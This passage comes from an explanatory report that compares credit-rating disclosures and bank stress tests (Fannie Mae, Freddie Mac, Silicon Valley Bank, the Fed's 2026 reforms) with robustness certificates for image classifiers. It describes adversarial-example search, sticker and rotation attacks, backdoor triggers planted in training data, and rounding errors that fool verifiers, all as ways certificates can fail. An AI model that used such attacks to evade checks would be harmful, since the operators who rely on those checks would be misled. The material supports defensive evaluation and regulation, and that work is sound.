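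It can be difficult for an examiner to judge whether a disclosure is specific enough. "A significant fall in house prices could lead to a downgrade" is true of almost any mortgage security, and an agency could copy it from form to form. "If house prices fall by 5%, this rating would drop from AAA to A" is a claim that readers can check against events. One commenter wanted agencies to be that precise, and gave a 5% fall as an example. The SEC broadly agreed that agencies must specify the factors that could change a rating, but it let them choose the market conditions. A simple check is whether a sentence could be used unchanged on another security's form.

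The law also bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC can object if an agency fails to disclose that its rating depends on rising house prices, but it can't tell the agency to assume something else. Readers also can't count on being able to compare figures across agencies. S&P doubted that this would be possible, and the SEC answered that figures need only be comparable within each agency.

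Compliance is still a problem. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *US SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report on NRSROs* (2024), SEC staff made 29 findings about agencies in the report published in February 2024. Eight concerned disclosure or reporting under several provisions, including the one requiring the form, so the total can't be used to tell how many forms had vague assumptions. The petition to the SEC asked for future reports to name the agencies, since an investor who learns that some agency's disclosures were deficient needs to know which one.

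There is little evidence that investors read the form or that it has changed prices. The closest evidence is from Kim, Park and Wilson (2021), who studied disclosures that a 2006 law required from rating agencies. Investment at the affected companies became more sensitive to share prices, and the researchers connect this to investors worrying less about accounting fraud. So disclosure by rating agencies can change behaviour, but the study covers companies rather than mortgage pools, and the law predates the five-assumption form.

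The petition's signatories, who were asking for stricter rules, argue that ratings are as uninformative as before the crisis. The evidence on the form neither establishes nor refutes this claim. Similar worries have appeared about private loans, a newer market. The *ESMA public response annex* (2026), a collection of press articles, includes an October 2025 Financial Times report that the Bank for International Settlements had warned that ratings of these loans may be "systemically" inflated. The US form is little help to outsiders when a rating is not public, because the agency has to show the form only to people who can see the rating.

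### A similar sheet for an AI certificate

Most items on the US form would transfer easily to AI. The lender in the first section certified that an approval would stand if neither of the applicant's two inputs was wrong by more than 0.1. Its sheet might look like this:

| Item on the rating form | Entry on the lender's sheet |
|---|---|
| Version of the method | Versions of the scoring model and the certifying software |
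| Main assumptions, including correlations | Each input may be wrong by up to 0.1, and both may be wrong at once |
| Limitations and excluded risks | Does not cover larger errors, or show that the applicant will repay |
| Quality and limits of the data | Size and date of the audit in which 8% of applicants misstated an input by more than 0.1 |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid for the certificate, and what else they buy from the certifier |
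| Factors likely to change the result | A new application form or a retrained model |
| Past performance and expected losses | Wrongful approvals so far, the 8% upper limit, and the average loss on each |

Item 13 would then need worked examples. One is the confusing application form from the first section, which raised the upper limit on wrongful approvals from 8% to 15%. In another, the lender retrains the model and the weight on the first input rises from 3 to 5, so an applicant who clears the threshold by 0.4 is certified only for errors up to 0.067. In a third, there is a 2% chance that the deployed software differs from the analysed version in a way that matters, which raises the original 8% limit to 10%.

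The sheet should also include at least one example in which several assumptions fail together. After retraining, the relevant figure is the share of applicants who misstate an input by more than 0.067. The lender doesn't know that share because the audit counted only errors above 0.1, and a list of examples in which only one assumption fails at a time wouldn't show this.

The rating form has no item for an attacker, though it arguably should, because issuers could choose loans that an agency's model overrated. The omission is more serious for AI. The lender's sheet should state who could push an input outside the certified set, what they would gain and how much effort it would take.

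One commenter wanted each rating agency to state how long it expected a rating to remain valid. The SEC did not adopt the proposal, but the lender could usefully put an expiry date on its certificate and end the certificate early if the model changes or misstatements exceed 10%. An examiner would then also know what to monitor.

The sheet is useful only if someone reads it. The instructions for use that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems could include similar information, but a lender's customers are unlikely to study them, just as few bond buyers questioned Fitch. The regulator has the most reason to read the sheet. If it regulates every certified system more lightly, whatever the sheet contains, developers will have an incentive to collect certificates, as banks had to collect AAA securities. The regulator could instead make lighter treatment depend on specific entries, such as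 a recent audit of the 8% figure, and withdraw it when those entries go out of date.

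## Stress tests in which the regulator chooses the scenario

Banks and rating agencies gain from assumptions that make their results look better, so one remedy is for the regulator to choose the assumptions. In a supervisory stress test, the authority writes an adverse economic scenario and calculates whether each bank would have enough capital left. But a regulator can also choose badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two US mortgage giants, passed a test of this kind every quarter for six years and became insolvent in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after interest rates rose sharply, whereas rates stayed low or fell in the official US scenarios of the time.

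### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The US authorities first tested the largest banks this way in February 2009, and the Federal Reserve later made the test annual. The test starts with a scenario, a set of paths for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables over about two years. In this year's scenario (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%.

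The Fed then uses its own models to project each bank's losses and income. Suppose a bank has $11 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Its capital ratio is 11%. If the models project $7 billion of losses and $4 billion of income, capital falls to $8 billion, or 8%. The minimum is 4.5%, so the bank passes.

The result also affects how much capital the bank must hold from then on. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends (say 0.5 points) to the fall of 3 percentage points and requires the bank to hold the total as a buffer above the minimum. This bank therefore needs 8%, and if it falls below that level, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. A harsher scenario costs money even for banks that would survive it, so banks care a great deal about its design.

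In the 2026 test, the 32 banks had projected losses of more than $708 billion, but their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points and all stayed above the minimum.

In the notation of the first section, P is "capital stays above the minimum", and U contains one scenario or a handful. No real recession will follow a scenario exactly, so on a literal reading the coverage gap is 100%. The test is useful only if we also assume that a bank which survives the scenario would survive anything milder. The assumption is reasonable for unemployment and house prices, because a smaller recession means fewer defaults. It doesn't work for interest rates, because neither direction is milder for every bank. A bank with many long-term bonds gains when rates fall and loses when they rise, so surviving a fall is no evidence that it would survive a rise.

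### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, and by June 2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of US mortgage debt. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. Frame, Gerardi and Willen describe the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). The law required the companies to be able to survive ten bad years, both with sharply higher interest rates and with sharply lower ones. It also required the test's mortgage losses to be "reasonably related" to the worst that any sizeable group of neighbouring states had suffered. OFHEO based the losses on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and it took its house prices from a region that includes three of those states.

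OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test, which came into force in 2002. The economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded in the series *Fannie Mae Papers* that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters, although according to Fannie Mae's later corrected accounts, it barely met the requirement in 2003. The government took control of both companies in September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

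OFHEO estimated its model of mortgage defaults from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. To see how much this mattered, Frame and colleagues applied the model to 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They gave it the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so that any error would come from the model, not the scenario. The model predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5% in both 2007 and 2008. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

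The researchers then re-estimated the same model every quarter from the previous seven years of data, which roughly halved the errors after 2006. The effect of small deposits had changed the most. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. Another version of the model added credit scores, missing paperwork, local unemployment and county-level house prices, and nearly all the further improvement came from the last two.

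The companies had to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed, whatever the test showed. The test could therefore indicate a problem only if it projected losses above that minimum.

| Default model | Losses first pass 0.45%, with OFHEO's house prices | Losses first pass 0.45%, with actual house prices after 2006 | Projected loss at the takeover, with OFHEO's house prices |
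|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Late 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 | 3.7% |

The published model therefore signaled trouble in the quarter when the companies failed. It projected losses of $510 million on $100 billion of mortgages, while the most complete model projected $3.7 billion.

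The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would rise by 2% over the first two and a half years and then fall by 11% from their peak, while actual prices fell by 18%. The early rise made the test especially lenient, because loans are most likely to default in their first few years. Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO much for underestimating the fall. Few people expected a national slump on that scale, and a scenario so extreme that the companies could never fail might do more harm than good. OFHEO's failure to update the model is harder to excuse, because even with OFHEO's own house prices, the re-estimated version crossed the 0.45% line in late 2007, while the official test still showed ample capital in early 2008.

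Another assumption, "no new business", limited the test to mortgages that the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 or 2007, so no test in 2005 could have included them. Taken at face value, the results imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers find implausible. In 2002 Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO not to include future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative. But assuming that a lender will make no more loans is also speculative, and much less likely to be right.

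A better model might not have saved the companies. The researchers knew which variables had turned out to matter, but even their best version gave its warning around the time the housing market turned. OFHEO would then have had to make both companies raise a lot of capital quickly or cut back on mortgages, which might have made the crisis worse.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year and costs $100 is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. If a bank declares that it will hold the bond to maturity, accounting rules let it keep reporting the bond's value as $100. The bank will get its $100 back at maturity, as long as withdrawals don't force it to sell the bond first.

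The Fed raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 4.5% in February 2023. In its severe stress scenarios for those two years, short-term rates stayed near zero or fell back to it. By the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in market value, almost as much as its $16 billion in equity. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of other bonds and a plan to raise capital. The next day, depositors, most of whom had far more in their accounts than the government insured, withdrew over $40 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. California's regulator took possession of the bank on March 10, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

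A scenario with rising rates almost certainly would not have caught this on its own, partly because SVB had never taken the test. Fortune (2023) reports that a 2018 law lightened the rules for banks with less than $250 billion in assets and that the Fed loosened its own rules the year after. SVB had about $210 billion, and its first supervisory stress test was due in 2024.

If the Fed had tested SVB earlier, the bank's accounting would have hidden most of the damage. The test would have kept the held-to-maturity bonds at their original value, and the rules also let banks of SVB's size leave unrealised losses on their other bonds out of regulatory capital. The Virginia Bankers Association, a lobby with reason to defend the 2018 law, is right that SVB's reported capital was strong "even at the end". It also doubts that a test built on broad economic scenarios would have found SVB's particular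 risks.

The annual test also measures capital over about two years and doesn't model a run on deposits. To expose SVB's weakness, the Fed would have had to include the bank in the test by 2022, raise rates in the scenario, value its bonds at market prices and ask what would happen if depositors left. Of these changes, only the rate increase concerns the scenario, while the others change who takes the test and what P is.

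SVB's problem did show up in a different kind of test, the liquidity stress test, which checks whether a bank could find enough cash if depositors withdrew their money. SVB "failed its own internal liquidity stress tests", according to the Fed's review of the failure, quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). SVB's managers responded partly by adopting less conservative assumptions, much as JPMorgan had done with its VaR. The review, led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, says the looser rules weakened supervision. It also concedes, as the ABA Banking Journal noted, that "higher supervisory and regulatory requirements may not have prevented the firm's failure".

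Interest rates still fall in the Fed's 2026 scenario, though by less than in the 2025 scenario. Banks therefore record gains on their bonds during the hypothetical recession.

### Should the regulator publish the test?

The 1992 law required OFHEO to make its test public, put it out for comment and describe it precisely enough for anyone to run it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", and the agency published every equation and parameter. Frame and colleagues believe that this made the test cumbersome to change and turned it into a compliance exercise. The companies knew exactly what the model measured, so they had less reason to invest in managing other risks.

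Disclosure was probably not the only reason the model went stale. OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After the agency investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, one budget measure for 2005 would have withheld money from it until it had a new director. OFHEO made technical amendments to the rule in 2006, so the law did not forbid changes. It could also have published a procedure, such as "re-estimate every quarter from the last seven years of data", instead of fixed numbers. Anyone could still have reproduced the results, and the parameters would have kept up with the market.

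Publishing the model also lets banks fit their portfolios to the test. Suppose the model assigns a 3% loss to every mortgage with a 20% deposit, however unstable the borrower's income. Borrowers with unstable incomes pay higher interest, but their loans would lose 6% in a recession. A bank that swaps $10 billion of ordinary mortgages for these riskier ones earns more and gets the same test result, but its losses in a recession would rise by $300 million. If ten banks do the same, the test understates their combined losses in that recession by $3 billion.

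The mortgage companies provide only weak evidence of such behaviour. OFHEO's model did not account for missing paperwork, and loans with reduced paperwork grew to around 10% of the companies' mortgages by early 2005. But adding paperwork to the model made no significant difference to its forecasts. The German loan data in the section on bank capital models are better evidence that banks respond to what a capital rule measures, although those banks supplied the estimates themselves.

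Another danger is that banks might replace their own models with the regulator's, because the regulator's result is the one that counts. In the earlier mortgage example, the reviewer found a gap of 440 defaults only because the bank had a second model to compare.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. If a hidden model overstates credit card losses, a card lender must hold too much capital and can't show why the figure is wrong. Outside experts can't effectively challenge a model they have never seen. Secrecy is also arguably unfair, because the result binds the bank like a rule, and US agencies normally have to seek public comment on rules. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the tests had been too opaque from the start, that results varied too much from year to year, and that banks had no real way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

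### The Federal Reserve's new rules

A 2024 lawsuit by banking groups pushed the Fed to act. According to Hintze (2026), the groups complained that the Fed's opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. On October 24, 2025, the Fed issued two proposals, summarised by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). In the first, it asked for comment on the models and on a lasting process for disclosing them. In the second, it asked for comment on the scenarios for 2026.

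The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account. The Fed will seek comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks, and the larger loss will count. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two stress test results.

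The Fed expects its changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, without much effect on their overall level. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure for averaging alone. Let x be a bank's result in a given year:

> change in the average = (this year's x − x two years ago) / 2

When the buffer is set by the average of a bank's last two results, it changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. If results vary independently from year to year, that difference is typically the same size as the difference between consecutive results, so averaging halves the swings in the buffer. It also delays the buffer's response to changes in risk. If a bank takes more risk and its result rises from 3% to 5%, its buffer rises to only 4% in the first year.

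Barr, who stayed on as a governor, cast the vote against. When the proposals came out in 2025, he warned that gaming and less conservative modelling could make projections too optimistic. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he also objected that public comment would make the tests "stagnate". He pointed to the board's decision to leave banks' buffers at their old levels until 2027, when the test will use models that take account of public comments. The 2026 results therefore did not change any bank's requirements.

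That freeze gives his warning some support, because the first effect of the new process was to delay an update. But a one-year pause is much less serious than OFHEO's failure to re-estimate its model at all, and the Fed does not depend on Congress for its budget. Much will depend on which changes the Fed treats as material. If it can re-estimate parameters each year without a new round of comment, it can avoid OFHEO's worst mistake.

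A bank can't game a scenario by adjusting its balance sheet if the Fed publishes the scenario after the date it measures the balance sheet. The final rules change the test's calendar, but a published model stays much the same from year to year, so banks can still fit their portfolios to it.

American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that Barr would instead make the tests non-binding and raise minimum capital requirements. 鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, likewise wants supervisors to use the tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. If the tests were non-binding, banks would have less incentive to game them and a weaker argument for due process, since they would lose less from an unfair result. But a higher minimum treats banks with very different risks more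 alike, and stress tests were supposed to better reflect those differences.

### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, the bank or its supervisor assumes that the bank has failed and looks for conditions that would cause the failure. British regulators have required banks to run these tests since 2010. A reverse stress test is a good way to examine a set of conditions that someone else has chosen, because it can reveal dangerous ones that they left out.

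Take an invented bank with $16 billion of capital. Its bonds lose $5 billion for each percentage point that interest rates rise, and gain as much for each point that they fall. Its loans lose $0.8 billion for each point that unemployment rises. At market prices, the bank has no capital left when:

> 5 × (rise in rates) + 0.8 × (rise in unemployment) ≥ 16

An ordinary test might simulate a recession in which unemployment rises by 6 points and rates fall by 2. The loans lose $4.8 billion and the bonds gain $10 billion, leaving the bank $5.2 billion better off. The reverse test shows that it would take a 20-point rise in unemployment alone to destroy the bank, but only a 3.2-point rise in rates. Between March 2022 and February 2023, rates rose by about 4.5 points.

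The bank might answer that it plans to keep the bonds until they mature, so only the bonds it has to sell should count. With rates up by 4.5 points, the full loss on the bonds is $22.5 billion, and the bank fails if it has to sell about 71% of them. The supervisor would then ask how quickly depositors could force such a sale. Even the 71% threshold overstates the bank's safety, because depositors may leave long before the capital is gone, as SVB's did.

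The same approach works for the lender's AI certificate in the first section. The smallest misstatement that could lead to a wrongful approval is just over 0.13 in the first input. A regulator can ask who could make that misstatement and what they would gain.

Reverse tests are harder with hundreds of variables, because many combinations of values can cause a failure and someone has to decide which are plausible. A bank that runs its own test has an incentive to report an extremely unlikely scenario, so a supervisor should ask for the mildest conditions that would cause a failure and for a list of the variables the bank allowed to change. A reverse test also relies on the same model as an ordinary one. If OFHEO had searched for the fall in house prices that would bankrupt Fannie Mae, its outdated model would have given a figure far too large.

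## Certified image classifiers and what their certificates cover

A reverse stress test identifies the mildest conditions that would make a bank fail, and attackers run much the same search on image classifiers. They start with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and look for the smallest change to its pixels that produces a different label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and people often can't tell it from the original. To find one, the attacker calculates how each pixel affects the score of a wrong label, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that score, and repeats.

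Developers can defend a classifier by training it on adversarial examples, but they then know only that the attacks they tried have failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many such defences. A certificate instead proves that no attack within a stated set can change the label, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

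### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. Other researchers had already proved weaker guarantees for the method when Cohen and colleagues gave it its name and standard form. Their procedure for one picture has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture, adding a random amount to every colour value, and see which label the classifier gives most often. The random amounts come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
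2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The limit may be too high with probability at most α, here 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, convert it to a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The conversion is:

> R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

pA is the lower limit for the winning label, and pB is an upper limit for any other label, which the procedure sets to 1 − pA. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a bell-curve variable stays below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. The majority label is then the same for every picture less than R away from the original. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

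To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that would be worst for the defender, given the votes. With two labels, it is one with a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path. Moving the picture a distance r towards that boundary lowers the winning label's share of the votes to:

> Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The share stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), and any other classifier with the same pA keeps at least as large a share.

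Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Then the certified radius R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in which ordinary picture files store brightness. If the attacker concentrates the change instead, a distance of 1.0 is enough, by the researchers' figures, to change ten pixels by 80 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps. But a sticker 50 pixels square that changes each value under it by 0.5 moves the picture a distance of about 43, far outside the certified radius.

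α adds a chance of at most one in 1,000 that the random copies were misleading and the certificate is false. Among 10,000 certificates, up to about ten could be false. This limit applies to a single run of the procedure. A developer who runs it 20 times on each picture and keeps the largest radius raises the chance to as much as 2%, so a regulator should ask how many runs there were.

The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the lower limit on pA is α^(1/n), by the same reasoning as for error-free trials in the section on US bank guidance. With σ at 0.5, unanimous votes give a certified radius of 1.23 from 1,000 copies and 1.91 from 100,000. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 categories.

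The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote, not the original classifier inside it. If a firm certifies the smoothed classifier but sells a product that runs the original once per picture, none of the certificates apply to the product. The firm could instead take fewer votes in daily use. With 100 votes, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% for 10,000 votes. An attacker can also make it abstain by altering a picture, within the certified radius, so that the votes are almost evenly split. The certificate still holds because the majority label has not changed, but an abstention is a failure if the system needs an answer.

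### Bound propagation and Lipschitz methods

Bound propagation starts with a range for every colour value, such as 0.50 to 0.52, and calculates the possible range of every number in the network, layer by layer. If the right label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no change within the starting ranges can alter the answer. The proof uses no sampling, so α is zero. For a single linear formula such as the credit score, the calculated range is exact, but in a deep network it soon becomes too wide, because the calculation doesn't track how the numbers depend on one another. If two numbers both equal x, and x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, their difference is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2. More exact methods soon become too slow on large networks, so developers mostly use small networks and train them to keep the ranges narrow, which usually makes them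 somewhat less accurate.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured that trade-off on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They trained a seven-layer network on adversarial examples and used it to teach a second network of the same design, which also learned to keep its ranges narrow. They then allowed every colour value to change by up to 2 steps in 255. The teacher withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4% of pictures, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten it tried within 1,000 seconds. The student withstood the attacks on 68.4%, and the verifier certified 65.1%. On unaltered pictures, the teacher was right 88.7% of the time and the student 79.2%.

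The student is therefore robust on between 65.1% and 68.4% of pictures, while the teacher could be robust on almost any share up to 72.4%. A regulator who required certificates would reject the teacher, although it may well be the more robust of the two. Developers should report both attack results, which give an upper limit on robustness, and certificates, which give a lower limit.

Lipschitz methods prove a limit on how much a network's scores can move for a given change in the picture. As with the credit score, the certified radius is the margin divided by the sensitivity. A developer can estimate a deep network's sensitivity by multiplying the limits for its layers, but the product is often much too high. If each of 32 layers can enlarge a change by up to 10%, the product allows a 21-fold increase, although hardly any change would be enlarged that much by every layer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu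 and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building a network from layers that preserve distances or shrink them, and scales it to two billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Certification takes little more computation than an ordinary run of the network and involves no sampling. However, a developer has to design the network this way from the start, so the method is of little use for an existing product.

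### Comparing certified accuracies

Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that are both correctly labelled and certified, means little without a radius and a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The loan applicant in the first section was 0.4 above the threshold, with weights of 3 and 1 on the two inputs. The same margin gives three different radii:

- 0.100 if size means the largest change to any one input (the ℓ∞ norm)
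- 0.126 if it means straight-line distance, as in randomized smoothing (ℓ2)
- 0.133 if it means the sum of the changes (ℓ1)

The choice hardly matters with two inputs but matters a great deal with thousands. The table gives some of the highest figures published in 2025 and 2026, including one for SortNet, an older design that still leads in its row. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) gets its results by putting an image generator in front of the classifier to remove the noise that smoothing adds, and training the classifier on the generator's worst mistakes.

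| Pictures | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 65.1% | 79.2% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.4% | 54.8% | Melis and colleagues, for SortNet |
| Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 28.2% | 40.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
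| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 64% | 79% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

The CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.7% isn't necessarily safer than the one with 65.1%, because each certificate covers some changes that the other doesn't. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. An ℓ2 distance of 36/255, spread evenly, changes each of them by about 0.65 of a step, whereas the ℓ∞ certificate covers changes of 2 steps to all of them at once. But the ℓ2 certificate covers a change of almost 36 steps to a single value, which the ℓ∞ certificate doesn't. As Cullen and colleagues point out, an attacker who isn't bound by the certified norm can use a different one.

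Smoothing appears far ahead of LipNeXt on ImageNet at radius 1.0, where both results use the same norm, but its 64% comes from only 100 photographs, so the 95% range for the true figure is about 54% to 73%. The best earlier version of the method in the comparison scored 59%, five photographs fewer. Each smoothing certificate also took 10,000 runs of the generator and the classifier and has a small chance of being false, whereas LipNeXt's certificates are exact, apart from rounding.

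For the ℓ1 norm, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The new method saves time by replacing the network with a linear approximation near each image. Before comparing the two figures, a regulator should ask whether the guarantee applies to the network itself or only to the approximation.

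### Wrong and attacked inputs

A certificate sets a lower limit on the distance from a picture to the nearest picture that the classifier labels differently. Researchers often describe this as a limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but Cullen and colleagues argue that this is true only if the original picture is clean and its label is right. A researcher with labelled test data can check this, but an operator usually can't. If an attacker has already altered the picture, the nearest picture with a different label may be one that the classifier labels correctly.

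Suppose a clean picture of a stop sign lies 0.8 from the boundary between "stop" and "speed limit". An attacker moves the picture 1.5 towards that boundary, so it ends up 0.7 past it. The classifier now labels it "speed limit" and may issue a certificate with a radius of up to 0.7. The operator can't tell this certificate from one for a genuine speed-limit sign.

Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input. It gives the same label with probability 0.75 whatever the picture, so every picture gets a certificate. If σ is 0.5 and one other label gets the remaining votes, the formula gives a radius of 0.25 × (0.67 + 0.67), or about 0.34. The true radius is infinite, because no change to the picture can affect the majority label. With ten equally common categories, the majority label is right for 10% of pictures.

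Certified accuracy would also be 10% here, because it counts only correct labels. It can still mislead when one category is much more common than the rest. If 95% of medical scans show healthy patients, a classifier that always answers "healthy" can have a certified accuracy of 95% at any radius while missing every sick patient. A regulator should therefore ask for certified accuracy separately for each category.

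Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable, actionable information that certification provides. An operator could, for example, have a person check uncertified pictures. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) builds a similar rule into the network, which assigns an extra label to inputs it cannot certify. This is useful, but an attacker could then overwhelm the staff by submitting many uncertifiable pictures.

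The conclusion is also slightly too strong, because a certificate is informative if the operator knows the attacker's limits. Suppose the attacker can change a picture by at most 0.5, and a picture arrives with a certificate of 0.7. The clean version must lie within 0.5 of it, so the classifier gives both the same label. That label could still be wrong, but the attack didn't make it wrong. The difficulty is knowing the attacker's limit. The certificate can't establish it, but another safeguard might, such as a check of each picture against a trusted copy.

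### Changes outside the certified set

An attacker may have no reason to keep changes small in the certified norm. Brightening every value of the 224-by-224 picture by 0.05 moves it by about 19, more than 16 times the radius of 1.16 in the example above, although a person would hardly notice. A small rotation can also move a picture far in this norm, because the pixels along every edge change. For this reason, Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, calls the usual certificates ineffective against such changes.

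To fix this, Weber adds the random noise to the rotation angle, or to the amount of blur or brightness, instead of to the pixels. The vote then certifies a range of angles. For rotation, the proof must also account for the errors introduced when a computer redraws the turned picture on a square grid. The method can cover some combinations, such as rotation with a change in brightness, but someone has to name the transformations in advance.

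An ordinary certificate does not cover attacks that target the training data or the model itself instead of the picture being classified. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples in the training data so that the finished classifier responds to a hidden trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture. Weber has a separate certificate for this, which also adds noise to the training data. Cullen and colleagues also mention attacks that steal the model.

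Rounding errors, which Szász and colleagues used to fool verifiers, can make a certificate false even for inputs in the set it covers. A verifier can account for this by calculating a limit on the accumulated error and subtracting it from the margin. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding noise to published statistics, and researchers in that field had to deal with rounding attacks after the basic theorems were in place. Cullen and colleagues recommend learning from their experience and point to OpenDP, a public project whose contributors check both the code and the proofs.

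Defenders of certification reply that the theorem still rules out a whole class of attacks, which no amount of testing can do. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security without making it complete, but they worry that people who hear "guarantee" will neglect other safeguards. They call for research on how users understand these claims, so for now this is a plausible but unconfirmed prediction. Both sides can be right, and a regulator could accept the theorem as evidence about the changes it covers while requiring separate tests for stickers, rotations and bad lighting.

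### Guarantees for a whole population

A regulator will rarely care about a classifier's behavior on a single image. Engineers can try to verify a network over its whole operating range if it has only a few inputs, as networks for aircraft collision avoidance do, but an image classifier has far too many inputs for that. The alternative is to test a sample of images and draw a statistical conclusion about the rest.

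In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a test that they hope developers can use to satisfy rules such as the EU AI Act. It concerns a model's adversarial risk, the share of all inputs that the model labels correctly before an attack and wrongly after it. A model passes as (α, ζ)-safe if the test rejects the hypothesis that this risk is above α. The chance of passing a model whose risk is above α is at most ζ. The notation is confusing because ζ here corresponds to α in randomized smoothing.

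The attacker may choose settings, such as the number and size of the steps, and the model must pass for the worst of them. If α and ζ are both 5%, 59 test pictures are enough to pass a simple binomial test for one setting when no attack succeeds, and with 1,000 pictures the model can pass with up to 38 successful attacks. If attacks succeed on 20 of the 1,000 pictures under each of 99 settings and on 45 under one other, the model fails. Trying every setting can take a long time, so Feng and colleagues use a search method that concentrates on the most promising ones.

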